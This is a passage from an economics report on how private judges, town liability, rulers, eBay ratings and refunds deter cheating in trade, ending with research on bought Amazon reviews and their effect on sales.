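Suppose merchants make one trade at each fair, with the same payoffs as in the forest trade, and δ is 0.95 from one fair to the next. The fee is 3 and a complaint costs 4. The judge awards victims 6, but paying this costs the cheat 12, because half the value is lost in selling goods and sending the money. An honest merchant gets 25 minus the fee, or 22, which is 12 more than the 10 he would get by not trading. The table works backwards from the last decision.

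| Decision | Merchant who follows the rules | Merchant who breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay a judgment | Loses 12 once | Loses 12 at every later fair, or 228 in today's terms |
| Whether to complain | Pays 4 and receives 6 | Receives nothing |
| Whether to trade honestly | Gets 25 | Gets 30, then pays 12 |
| Whether to ask the judge first | Pays 3, then gets 25 | Gets 10 |

Merchants pay to check a partner's record because only those who have paid can complain to the judge, and a partner will cheat anyone who can't complain. Without this rule, merchants would be tempted to save the fee, since checking mainly benefits other merchants. Cheats fear a bad record only if people look at it. As long as everyone follows the rules, the judge always reports that the partner owes nothing, so merchants are in effect paying for the right to complain.

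Merchants also need no reward for refusing to trade with someone who has an unpaid judgment. That person has nothing left to lose and will leave an empty bag, so leaving a full one would be a waste. The refusal can't be mistaken for cheating, as it can on a first-order record, because the judge records only unpaid judgments. The refused merchant can't complain to the judge either, because he gains nothing by paying the fee and so won't have paid it.

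A record-keeper can thus replace knowledge of everyone's history. A merchant needs only one yes-or-no answer from the judge, instead of having to find a stranger's previous partners and ask each of them what had happened.

### How high the costs can be

In the rescaled payoffs, let Q be the fee, C the cost of a complaint, J the judgment and f(J) what it costs the cheat to pay it. The arrangement has to meet three conditions:

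- f(J) ≥ g, so that cheating and then paying is unprofitable.
- J ≥ C, so that victims complain.
- f(J) ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), so that cheats would rather pay than lose their future trade.

Some judgment satisfies all three if (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) is at least as large as both g and f(C). In the example, any judgment from 4 to 114 works. A judgment of 150 would deter nobody, because paying it would cost the cheat 300, more than the 228 that future trade is worth. The cheat would refuse, and a victim who expected this wouldn't pay 4 to complain. With the smallest workable judgment, δ has to be at least 0.4, compared with 0.25 for a fixed pair.

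The judgment only has to make complaining worthwhile, even if it leaves most of the victim's loss uncompensated. In the example, the victim loses 20 and recovers 2 after paying for the complaint.

Milgrom and colleagues show that the costs can be high. In one of their examples g is 6, the fee takes a third of the gain from honest trade, a complaint costs three times that gain, and half of any payment is lost on the way. Merchants still trade honestly at a δ of 0.9. (The paper lists the judgment in this case as 6, but by its own formulas 6 is the cost to the cheat and the victim receives 3.)

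If everyone follows the rules, nobody cheats or complains, so merchants pay only the fee. This assumes that honest trades never go wrong and that the judge always discovers the truth, which the Jewish court in Fustat could not do when an agent sold goods overseas. Accidents alone would do limited damage. If thieves stole one bag in twenty and the judge always blamed the sender, an honest merchant would pay 12 about once every twenty fairs and then trade as before. These payments and complaints would waste an average of about 0.5 per merchant per fair. But the judge must be able to recognise people, because a merchant who could return under a new name would never pay.

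### A judge who asks for bribes

A judge whose report can end a merchant's career could demand bribes from honest merchants by threatening to report, falsely, that they have unpaid judgments.

Milgrom and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which the judge gains nothing by demanding bribes. Everyone expects that a merchant who pays once will be asked at every later fair for everything they could make there. A merchant who pays can therefore trade at one more fair but has no later profits to protect, so they would cheat at that fair and ignore the judgment. This would earn them 17 more than staying out, minus the bribe. A merchant who refuses misses one fair and then trades normally, which is worth 228. The merchant would therefore refuse to pay even a bribe of 1, and the judge would collect nothing and lose the fee.

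For this to work in the example, δ must be at least 0.59. The general condition is g ≤ (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ), which is stricter than the condition for paying judgments when complaints cost little. Whether this works also depends on what merchants expect. If they thought one small bribe would satisfy the judge for good, many would pay it.

Bribes from cheats are harder to prevent. A merchant with an unpaid judgment could make 17 from one more victim if the judge gave a clean report, and could share the money with the judge. Both would gain, and they could do it again at the next fair. Milgrom and colleagues call this the most difficult problem and leave it unsolved. (Operators of illegal online markets, who often hold their customers' money, can also simply steal it.)

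### When merchants disagree about what cheating is

In this model, everyone agrees on what counts as cheating, and the judge finds out whether it happened. Real merchants often agree on the facts but argue about the contract, for instance over whether cloth that arrived two weeks late counts as delivered. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) shows that a third party can deter cheating in such cases too, by giving buyers a common standard for deciding when to boycott.

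Suppose two buyers each pay a seller 60 in advance for goods worth 100 to them. Supplying the goods costs the seller 35. In one season out of five, the seller can save the 35 by delivering something worthless to a buyer. Each buyer who stays away the next season costs the seller a profit of 25, so it again takes both buyers staying away to deter the cheating.

A buyer who wasn't the victim gives up an average profit of 20 by joining the boycott. The reason to join is that the same standard may protect that buyer later. If it covered every wrong the buyer cared about, deterrence would be worth another 20 every season. At δ = 0.95, joining is worthwhile even if the standard covers only about 5 per cent of those wrongs. The buyer who starts the boycott must stay away for two seasons without knowing whether the other buyer will follow. If there is a one in two chance that the other buyer will,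 the standard has to cover about 22 per cent of those wrongs for starting the boycott to be worthwhile.

Once a joint boycott has succeeded, each buyer joins later ones to show the other that the standard still suits them. If one buyer stays out, the other concludes that the standard no longer suits that buyer, and the boycotts end. Hadfield and Weingast argue that a standard is more likely to survive if it is public, stable and general, because nobody will give up profits to enforce rules that protect only someone else. But the standard only needs to protect people whose help is needed to enforce it. If a boycott by rich buyers is enough to deter the seller, the standard need not protect poor buyers.

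Online marketplaces that settle disputes also interpret contracts in this way, though they can usually exclude a seller themselves.

### What the records of the fairs show

Historians have not found judges of this kind in Champagne. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) argue that public courts enforced contracts there and could use force.

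The counts of Champagne, who ruled the region almost independently of France until 1285, ran courts at several levels, and foreign merchants could use most of them. By the 1170s the counts were also appointing fair-wardens, who by the 1220s held a court throughout each fair where merchants could register contracts and pursue debtors. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. According to Edwards and Ogilvie, Milgrom and colleagues mistook these wardens for private judges. Merchants could appeal against the wardens' decisions to the ruler's higher courts.

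Merchants could also choose town or church courts, which competed for their business. At one of the fairs in Provins, a priory had sole jurisdiction for the first seven days, and its court was so popular that it usually sat until midnight on the seventh. None of these courts seems to have applied a separate code written by merchants. Emily Kadens, a law professor at Northwestern University, concludes that medieval merchants had little need for a law of their own, partly because local governments protected their rights.

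Some of this criticism does not apply to the model. Milgrom and colleagues write that the judge might be a local official, and that a lord could appoint the judges and tax the trade. They also accept that a merchant caught cheating at a fair would go to prison. They asked what happened after a cheat had left, when nobody in Champagne could seize the cheat's goods.

The two sides are closer on that question than they seem. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that debtors who had gone home usually paid because they could avoid the courts only by staying away from the fairs for good, and the trade they would lose was worth more than the debt. This is the model's third condition. But in their account, a debtor who came back would face arrest instead of a boycott, so other merchants didn't need to check anyone's record or refuse to trade.

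The model depends mainly on the fee and the query, which have little support in the records. Milgrom and colleagues concede that merchants at the fairs did not have to ask about a partner. They believe the authorities achieved the same result by keeping out anyone who was not in good standing. But Edwards and Ogilvie found only two mentions of bans from the fairs before 1260, one to guarantee a loan to the countess of Flanders and the other over a kidnapping and robbery. The fairs are not an example of such a judge, though the model remains a sound account of how one could work.

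### Making a whole town liable

The threat of losing future trade does not deter a merchant who has no plans to return. Greif (2006), in *History Lessons*, argues that such a merchant could still be deterred because his neighbours planned to return. Under what Greif calls the community responsibility system, if a merchant from one town failed to pay a merchant from another, and the debtor's town did not cover the loss, the creditor's town could seize the goods of anyone from the debtor's town.

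Suppose ten merchants from Florence regularly visit a fair where honest trade is worth 15 more to each of them than not trading. At δ = 0.95, their future trade is worth 2,850 in total. An eleventh Florentine, on a last visit, leaves an empty bag and gains 5, while the victim loses 20. Florence is better off paying the victim 20 than losing the trade, and it can recover the money from the cheat. The cheat then loses 15 overall, so even someone who will never come back has a reason to be honest. The victim needs to know which town the cheat comes from, but not how the cheat has behaved in the past.

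This system needs no impartial court above both towns, but it depends heavily on the courts within them, because one has to seize the goods of the cheat's neighbours and the other has to make him pay. In *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, Greif says that each community's own means of enforcing contracts were central to the system. Reputation gave a biased court a reason to be fair to outsiders, but it did not replace the court's power over its own citizens. Greif describes the Maghribi coalition as working without a court's power.

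Edwards and Ogilvie doubt that the system explains the success of the fairs. The count's charter of 1245 freed some Italian and Provençal merchants from the wardens but put them under his personal jurisdiction. This contradicts Greif's claim that the fair authorities gave up jurisdiction over visiting merchants and left them to their own communities. Only the Italians and Provençals had consuls who could judge disputes, and only disputes among their own members. The Flemish, one of the most important groups, had no such consuls.

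The wardens of the fairs began to use collective punishment after about 1260. If a debtor had left, they wrote to the authorities where he was and asked them to enforce payment. After at least three letters, they could threaten to ban all merchants under those authorities from the fairs. In 1299 they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor decided there was no debt, and the wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London.

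Edwards and Ogilvie take this to show that the wardens were punishing a court that had refused to help, rather than the debtor's community. But the London merchants had nothing to do with the debt. The wardens threatened them to pressure their mayor, which is how Greif's system is supposed to work. In another case, from the early 1290s, Florentine merchants recovered a debt by having their own city pressure the court in Venice.

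Greif therefore seems right about the incentive, at least for the later years, but the fairs had flourished for about eighty years before the wardens began using it to collect debts. Collecting debts this way was also slow. Florence once replied that it was too busy and put the wardens off for four years, and London put them off for seven.

### Why a ruler would protect strangers

If the fairs relied on rulers who could use force, those rulers needed a reason to use it well. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, assume that the enforcer benefits when producers cooperate, much as a ruler collects taxes from trade. He punishes a cheat, even though doing so leaves him worse off at first, because cooperation then resumes instead of ending for good.

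Suppose there are ten producers, and each one's cooperation is worth 1 a month to the enforcer and to every other producer. At δ = 0.95, the enforcer's future benefits are worth 190, so he is willing to spend up to 190 on punishing one cheat. If the other nine producers also boycotted by not cooperating for a month, the cheat and the enforcer would each lose about 8.6 in today's terms, and the enforcer would be willing to spend 8.6 less on punishment. The boycott therefore helps only if each unit the enforcer spends hurts the cheat by less than one unit. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that where force is effective, the community should leave cheats to the enforcer and threaten to withdraw cooperation only if he fails to act.

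State enforcement can also make trade cheaper. Milgrom and colleagues note that if a state can seize a debtor's property, merchants no longer have to pay to check one another's records, though they must fund the state.

The fairs brought the counts of Champagne a large income, which gave them a strong reason to protect merchants. In 1148, after a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins, the count demanded compensation from the regent of France, writing that such an injury "tends to nothing less than the ruin of my fairs". Because of this income, the counts also did not need to raise money by selling local merchants privileges over foreigners.

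Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285, and King Philip IV had priorities other than the fairs. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested all the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods for the king's benefit. Flemish merchants who couldn't pay their debts because of this were then banned from the fairs. The crown also repeatedly made Italian merchants pay to keep trading in France. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from about 5,800 livres around 1275 to 3,320 in 1298–99 and 1,760 around 1310.

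Other causes contributed to the decline, especially the spread of war across Europe after about 1315, but Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the fighting came too late to have started it. The merchants did withdraw their trade, as merchants do in the model when an enforcer betrays them, but the prospect of losing it had not restrained the king. Fair revenue was probably a much smaller share of his income than it had been of the counts', and he wanted money immediately for a war. The merchants could not sue him in any court, and many took their business to Bruges.

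## Seller ratings on eBay

The first buyers on eBay, an auction site that opened in 1995, sent money to strangers after seeing only a description and perhaps a photograph. A merchant who bought cloth from a sample at the Champagne fairs could complain to the wardens, but eBay's buyers had almost nobody to complain to. Suing was rarely worth the trouble, since the median item sold for less than $15 in early sales data cited by Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) in *The value of reputation on eBay*. Most buyers couldn't threaten to take their custom elsewhere either, because 89 per cent of encounters over five months were between people who dealt with each other only once. To address this, eBay let traders publish ratings of one another.

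### How a sale and its ratings work

In eBay's early years, the winner of an auction normally paid first and the seller then posted the goods. Few people used escrow services. After the sale, each side could rate the other as positive, neutral or negative and add a line of text. eBay showed the seller's score next to every listing. The score was the number of users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. A seller with 2,000 positive ratings and 40 negative ones therefore had a score of 1,960 and looked better than a seller with 1,500 positives and no negatives. Buyers had to click on the score and scroll through the comments to find the negatives.

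About half of buyers left a rating, although they gained nothing by it, and sellers received negative ratings only 1 per cent of the time. eBay has changed the rules repeatedly since then. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) describes the changes up to 2008, and eBay's *Feedback policy* for Australia covers the latest ones.

| Date | Change |
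|---|---|
| February 1996 | Any user can rate any other, whether or not they have traded |
| February 2000 | Only the two parties to a sale can rate each other |
| 2003 | eBay shows the percentage of positive ratings next to the score |
| May 2007 | Buyers can also give sellers one to five stars on four aspects of the sale, and sellers see only the averages |
| May 2008 | Sellers can give buyers a positive rating or none |
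| March 2026 | eBay leaves a positive rating itself if a tracked parcel arrives on time and the buyer neither reports a problem nor leaves a rating |
| May 2026 | eBay stops removing negative and neutral ratings in some disputes over returns |

Buyers now pay eBay, which passes the money on to the seller. Sellers still cannot criticise buyers, even in words, because eBay's *Feedback misuse policy* for Britain forbids sellers from adding a negative comment to a positive rating.

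### Why honest sellers must earn a premium

Klein and Leffler (1981) and Shapiro (1983) worked out how much a good name has to be worth to keep a seller honest. Let s be what the seller saves by cheating on one sale and m the margin on an honest sale. If cheating once ends the seller's trade for good, honesty pays when

**s ≤ mδ/(1 − δ)**.

This is the fixed-pair condition with g equal to s/m. What the theory adds is the price, because competition between sellers pushes m down.

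Suppose an item is worth 5 to the seller, like a bag in the forest trade, and the buyer pays 8 in advance. The seller makes 3 by shipping the item and would save 5 by keeping it. With one sale a month and δ at 0.95, future margins are worth 57, so the seller ships. But if rivals drive the price down to 5, there is no margin left and every seller would rather keep the item. Shipping is the better choice only at prices of about 5.26 or more. A buyer should turn down an offer at 5.10, because that seller's future margins are worth only 1.90. Buyers' distrust of such low offers therefore keeps the price from falling below about 5.26.

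An extra 0.26 on every sale would normally attract new sellers until the premium vanished. In Klein and Leffler's account, sellers compete the premium away by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising a brand. In Shapiro's, new sellers trade at a loss until buyers trust them. If buyers expect nothing from an unknown seller, they will pay nothing for the first item, and a seller who ships it anyway loses 5. The later premiums are together worth 5, which just covers that loss. A cheat who returns under a new name has to bear the loss again, much as newcomers pay dues in Friedman and Resnick's model.

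None of this restrains a seller who is about to quit. At a price of 8, honesty pays only if δ is at least 0.625, so a seller with an even chance of quitting each month will cheat, and one making a last sale will cheat at any price. A seller who is quitting can also cheat in bulk. Listing twelve items at once and shipping none saves 60 before the first complaint appears, more than the 57 the name is worth.

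### What buyers pay for a good name

Resnick and colleagues list at least fifteen earlier studies of whether ratings affected eBay prices. Most found an effect, but the results varied widely. In a study of golf clubs, sellers with more than 675 positive ratings earned about $46 more than new sellers, over 10 per cent of the average price. Three studies found no benefit from positive ratings. All but one of the fifteen compared different sellers. An experienced seller usually has more ratings, but may also write better listings, answer questions faster and stock better goods, and a researcher who sees only the listing can't easily separate the effect of ratings from the effects of these other advantages.

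John Swanson, a co-author of the paper, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He made up 200 pairs of similar lots and created seven new seller names. He used a random device to choose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell under a new one. The two lots appeared in different weeks, and he gave every buyer the same service. Two pairs were dropped because he had listed the lots in each pair at different starting prices.

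Swanson sold 63 per cent of the lots listed under his own name and 56 per cent of those under new names. The established name did better in 81 pairs, a new name did better in 58, and in the other 59 there was no difference or neither lot sold. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1 to +19 per cent. Some of the premium may have come from buyers' own memories of Swanson, because former customers made up 17 per cent of the bidders on lots under his own name and 11 per cent on lots under new names.

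Even this small premium could deter a busy dealer. A seller who kept the payment for a $15 lot and then had to trade under a new name would lose about $1.20 on each later lot, so after thirteen sales the losses would exceed the $15 gained. Swanson listed dozens of lots a week. The new names showed no sign of catching up during the experiment, even though some collected as many as 17 positive ratings. But this calculation assumes that a seller who cheats once has to give up the name, and a second experiment gives reason to doubt that.

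The researchers bought lots from three of the new names and left each one or two negative ratings, complaining that the goods were not as described. Swanson then sold another 35 pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair coming from a seller with a negative rating and the other from a seller without. The sellers with negatives sold 40 per cent of their lots and the others 46 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Buyers paid the two groups about the same.

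Buyers had good reason to care about a seller's past bad ratings. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings in 1999, those with no neutral or negative ratings received one on 0.7 per cent of their sales, while those who already had one received another on 2.5 per cent. Resnick and colleagues think most buyers looked only at the overall score, which one negative rating hardly changed. Cabral and Hortaçsu had found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. The experiment was also small, and the complaints were vague and came from accounts with no ratings of their own, which may have made them look suspicious.

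### After the first bad rating

A single negative rating seems to matter much more in the sales histories that Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006) compiled for *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*. Sellers' weekly sales grew by an average of 7 per cent a week before their first negative rating and shrank by 7 per cent a week afterwards. The version published in 2010 reports 5 per cent growth before and an 8 per cent decline after. At the 2010 rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 163 after ten weeks of growth, or 43 after ten weeks of decline.

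Later negative ratings had much less effect on sales than the first, and they arrived 25 per cent faster. One would expect this if sellers who have already lost much of their good name have less reason to make an effort. It could also happen if a seller's standards slipped for some other reason, such as illness or taking on too many orders, and the first negative rating was the first visible result. Sales, too, may have fallen partly because the seller was already cutting back.

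Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average. Some were probably exploiting a reputation they no longer needed, as the theory predicts for sellers about to quit. Others may have left because the bad ratings had ruined their business.

### Ratings compared with a regular partner

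In theory, a seller's record should deter cheating equally well whether one regular customer remembers it or thousands of strangers can look it up. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) tested this in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* with 144 people at Penn State, who alternated between buying and selling for 30 rounds. A buyer could pay 35 cents for an item that was worth 50 cents to the buyer and cost the seller 20 cents to supply. Each ended up with 50 cents if the seller shipped the item, but a seller who kept the money and shipped nothing ended up with 70 cents and left the buyer with none. On the usual scale, g was 4/3, four times the figure in the forest trade.

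A third of the participants met a different partner each time and knew nothing about them. Another third also met different partners, but buyers saw the seller's full shipping record. The rest kept the same partner throughout.

| | Strangers without records | Strangers with records | Fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often buyers bought | 37% | 56% | 83% |
| How often they bought from a seller with no sales yet | 65% | 77% | 93% |

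Records raised the number of completed trades among strangers to 2.8 times the level without them. Fixed partners completed 1.8 times as many trades as strangers with records, even though their buyers had no more information about the seller. In both groups with records, trade held up until the last two rounds and then collapsed, so much of the earlier honesty must have been meant to secure future sales.

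Bolton and colleagues attribute the gap between ratings and regular partners to benefits that go to other people. For example, a buyer who takes a risk on an untested seller produces information that only later buyers can use. Such purchases left the buyer with 31 cents on average, compared with 35 cents for not buying and 40 cents for buying from a seller who had shipped the last order. With a fixed partner, the buyer who takes the first risk also gets the later benefit.

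The second leak is that buyers' trust in a seller depended partly on how other sellers had treated them. Buyers dealing with a seller who had shipped the previous order bought about 67 per cent of the time if their own last purchase had arrived, but 58 per cent if another seller had cheated them. Honest sellers thus lost sales because others had cheated, and part of the reward for honesty went to the satisfied buyer's next seller. The experiment had only three sessions of each kind, and its ratings were automatic and always accurate, whereas buyers on eBay had to decide whether to leave one.

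### Retaliation

Until 2008, a buyer who left a negative rating risked getting one back. This mattered most to buyers who also sold, since eBay added the ratings from both roles together. A seller could therefore discourage a negative rating by waiting for the buyer to rate first. In Klein and colleagues' earlier data, the seller rated first in only 37 per cent of the sales in which both left ratings. Buyers were also much more likely to leave a negative rating near the deadline, when the seller had less time to respond.

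Suppose cheating saves a seller $5 and a negative rating costs $15 in later sales. Cheating doesn't pay as long as at least one victim in three leaves a negative rating. If fear of retaliation silences three out of four, the expected cost falls to $3.75 and the seller will cheat, even though each negative rating still costs $15. Sellers might not have to retaliate often, because buyers who expect it keep quiet.

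In January 2008, eBay announced that sellers left retaliatory ratings eight times as often as buyers did, and that the difference had grown dramatically within a few years. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) found that this kind of reciprocity distorted the record on eBay and other platforms. They then tested two remedies in the laboratory. In one, neither side could see the other's rating until both had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed. In the other, buyers could give the seller an additional rating that the seller could not answer. These changes made records more accurate, and people then trusted one another more and completed more trades.

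eBay introduced a buyers-only rating of this kind in May 2007, and a year later it stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings altogether. Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 eBay users from July 2006 to July 2009 to see whether sellers then behaved better. They measured this with the star ratings, which had been anonymous since 2007, so fear of retaliation should not have affected them before or after the ban. The average rose from 4.71 to 4.76 stars. This looks tiny, but nearly all sellers had scores close to 5, and the rise was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers in the lower half improved by 0.09 stars and those in the upper half by 0.03.

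The improvement seems to have come from sellers making more effort rather than from bad sellers leaving. About 1.2 per cent of sellers stopped trading each month before the ban, and the estimated change afterwards was only 0.04 percentage points, although the data are also consistent with a rise of about a third in the monthly exit rate. Other research on the same ban found that the worst sellers lost market share, mainly by leaving, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from their departure.

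Klein and colleagues argue that many sellers stayed because behaving better was easy. Of the 470 negative comments they read from before the ban, 43 per cent mentioned poor communication, 38 per cent an item that never arrived, 18 per cent goods in poor condition and 12 per cent slow shipping. Answering messages takes little effort, but some of the sellers whose goods never arrived were presumably cheating. The ban also applied to all sellers at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The best evidence that the ban raised star ratings is the timing, since they had been flat for months and began to rise immediately afterwards.

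The ban left sellers with no public way to warn one another about bad buyers. These buyers can now threaten to leave a negative rating unless the seller gives them a partial refund, much as the judge at the fairs could extort bribes from honest merchants. Some sellers have tried to protect themselves through their terms of sale. One example eBay gives of a forbidden term is a demand for $500 from any buyer who leaves a negative rating without first contacting the seller.

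### Buyers who leave without complaining

Many dissatisfied buyers say nothing even when nobody can retaliate. In Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), *Learning from Online Ratings*, one obstacle to judging sellers from their records is that people are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. This helps to explain why the median user whom Klein and colleagues followed had 100 per cent positive ratings over the previous year. (Bought and faked ratings push scores up further.)

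Nosko and Tadelis (2015) used eBay's internal data to study these silent buyers. They divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, including those that nobody rated. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positives and one negative, but one has made 125 sales and the other 200. Buyers see 99 per cent positive in both cases, while Nosko and Tadelis's measure gives 79 per cent for the first and 50 per cent for the second. Buyers who dealt with a low-scoring seller on this measure were less likely to buy anything on eBay again.

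A buyer who leaves eBay after a bad purchase punishes eBay and all its other sellers, a mild form of contagion, while the seller responsible loses at most one customer. That seller has no reason to consider the loss to others, but eBay does. In an experiment, Nosko and Tadelis randomly chose a set of buyers and had eBay's search engine show them more of the sellers who scored high on their measure of quality. Those buyers were more likely to come back. An intermediary that controls which sellers people see can therefore penalise bad ones without publishing anything about them or waiting for a complaint.

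The automatic ratings that began in 2026 count many of these silent sales as positive. eBay told British sellers that the vast majority of sales go well and that good service had often gone unrecognised. According to 3Dsellers' *Automatic positive feedback for all eBay US sellers*, only about one buyer in three leaves a rating, and the American version of the rule adds a positive one seven days after tracked delivery if nobody has reported a problem. If every silent sale in the example qualified, the first seller's score would become 99.2 per cent and the second's 99.5 per cent. The second seller, whose buyers more often left no rating, would then look slightly better. eBay can still distinguish automatic ratings from those left by buyers when it ranks search results, but the public score would not show a difference that helped to predict which buyers would leave eBay.

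### Refunds and rulings

Resnick and colleagues wrote that eBay imposed no penalties on sellers apart from pursuing fraud. eBay now promises buyers a refund if an item doesn't arrive or doesn't match its description. It also decides disputed claims and tries to recover the money from the seller.

Refunds can deter even a seller who is about to quit. If an item is worth 5 to the seller and sells for 8, an honest seller makes 3. A seller who ships nothing keeps the 8 unless the buyer claims a refund. Cheating is therefore less profitable than honesty if more than five in eight victims claim. Victims also have a much better reason to claim a refund than to leave a rating, since they receive the money.

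*Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) studied how eBay's buyer protection interacted with the badge eBay gives to sellers with good records. Once buyers had protection, they paid a smaller premium for the badge, as expected when a bad purchase costs them less. Sellers' quality nevertheless rose, and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. The paper estimates that buyer protection increased total welfare by 2.9 per cent.

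A smaller premium weakens the incentive that Klein and Leffler described, so a guarantee has to deter cheating directly by enough to make up for it, and it may not. Cai, Jin, Liu and Zhou (2013) studied Eachnet, an early Chinese site similar to eBay, and found that stronger buyer protection led to less favourable evaluations. In their model, protection makes buyers more trusting, which attracts dishonest sellers and can tempt others to cheat more. One possible reason for the different results is who ultimately pays. If a site compensates buyers but cannot recover the money, its guarantee insures buyers without costing the cheat anything.

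By this report's definition, eBay is still an intermediary, because it cannot send anyone to seize a seller's stock. But it has much of what a court needs to deter ordinary cheating. It can deduct refunds from the payments it handles, and the sanctions it lists include removing listings, restricting activity and suspending accounts. The judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model could only report an unpaid judgment and rely on other merchants to refuse to trade with the debtor. eBay can suspend a seller's account, which stops the seller from listing anything, without help from other traders.

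How much these powers resemble a court's depends on the seller. Someone clearing out an attic can ignore a suspension. Someone who makes a living on the site agreed to its rules but can hardly leave without losing that income, so in practice eBay can impose a heavy fine. eBay has the most trouble reaching a seller who has withdrawn the money, closed the bank account and used a false identity. A court may not catch that seller either, but it can order a search, or imprison the seller if the police make an arrest.

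Rulings also have to be right, but an employee deciding whether a parcel contained a working camera has little more evidence than the Jewish court in Fustat had when an agent sold goods overseas. Sellers quoted in Value Added Resource's *Other Shoe Drops On eBay Automatic Positive Feedback* complain that a buyer can damage an item, return it for a full refund at the seller's expense and still leave a negative rating. The same outlet's *eBay Rolls Out New Feedback Removal Policy, Promises Human Review Of Requests* describes sellers' hopes that people would judge their appeals better than an automated process had.

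eBay has a reason to try to be fair to both sides, for it earns fees only if buyers and sellers keep trading, much as the counts of Champagne earned revenue from the fairs. It also operates under the law. Public authorities have dealt with online fraud from early on, and nearly two thirds of the 49,711 complaints that the American centre for internet fraud received in 2001 concerned auctions, undelivered goods or unpaid bills. For a $15 lot of postcards this was a remote threat, which makes the early years the better test of what ratings can do with little help from a court. The state now also affects the ratings themselves. eBay says it stopped removing some negative ratings in 2026 to comply with new regulations against practices that could appear to suppress them.

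## Bought and inflated ratings on Amazon, Airbnb and freelance platforms

Traders in Pei's model of editable records could erase bad entries but not invent good ones, whereas sellers on Amazon can buy good ratings. Unpaid ratings can also mislead, because a buyer may fear a bad rating in return or may not want to damage someone's livelihood. A rating deters cheating only if it depends on how the seller behaved, and payment, fear and sympathy all weaken that dependence.

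### How sellers buy reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) draws on data that research assistants collected inside private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Between March and October 2020, they found about 23 such groups on an average day, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new review requests a day, although many people probably belonged to several groups. Facebook kept deleting the groups, but new ones quickly replaced them. UCLA Anderson Review reports the researchers' estimate that sellers bought reviews for as many as 4.5 million products in a year.

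A seller who wants to buy Amazon reviews posts a picture of the product, and anyone who wants it for free sends a private message. The seller replies with search terms instead of a link, to avoid detection by Amazon. The reviewer finds the product, pays the normal price, waits about ten days and leaves five stars, preferably with a long text and photographs. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of products the seller adds a commission, $6.24 on average. Many of these reviewers never open the box, but Amazon labels their reviews verified purchases because they paid for the product.

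A later version of the study, in He's *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023), works out when this is profitable. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller pays the reviewer $27.37, including sales tax and the PayPal fee, and receives $23 from Amazon, which keeps 8 per cent. With the cost of making the product, the review costs $19.37. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it leads to 2.4 extra sales. If a better product costs $20 to make and sells for the same price, a review costs $24.37 and a sale earns only $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. In general, if λ is the share of the price left after production costs, the number of extra sales needed is

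**(1.175 − λ)/(λ − 0.08)**.

At a given price, buying reviews is most attractive to sellers who spend least on the product. A seller could also pay for a bad review of a rival's product, but this would cost the full $27.37, and the customers it put off might go to another competitor instead. In the groups that *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) covers, Amazon sellers bought only positive reviews.

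### What the reviews did for sales

The research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers. These products already averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, and only about 8 per cent had no reviews. Once recruiting began, weekly new reviews nearly doubled, the average new rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Ratings began to fall within two weeks, but the products kept their higher positions in Amazon's search results for at least two months after recruiting stopped.

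Many sellers also cut their prices and bought more advertising, so the reviews may not explain the whole increase. Amazon happened to create a comparison group in mid-March 2020, when it deleted reviews on an unusually large scale and without its usual delay, so sellers who had just started recruiting reviewers gained few or no reviews. The researchers compared 48 products from these sellers with 987 similar products whose sellers had recruited at other times.

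They measured sales by Amazon's sales rank, where 1 is the best seller. After recruiting began, the rank number rose by 22 per cent for the products caught in the purge and fell by 16 per cent for the others, so the second group's number was 31 per cent lower than if it had changed as the first group's did. When the researchers repeated the comparison with invented purge dates, they found no difference. The comparison group is small, though, and all its campaigns began around the first weeks of the pandemic, when people were changing how they shopped. The analysis adjusts for changes that affected all products in the same week, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

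When sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose by roughly 70 per cent. Average ratings ended up lower than before the campaign. Products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days did worst. Two months later, more than a fifth of their new reviews were one-star.

These results count against the view that the sellers who buy fake reviews mainly have good products. Dellarocas showed in 2006 that this could happen under some conditions, because such sellers gain most from being discovered. If that were the case here, buyers would have kept leaving good ratings after the campaign. But many seem to have received something worse than they expected, and they wrote more about product quality in their one-star reviews than buyers did in other one-star reviews. Some may have given one star to bring an inflated average back down, but in that case the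 average had probably misled them too.

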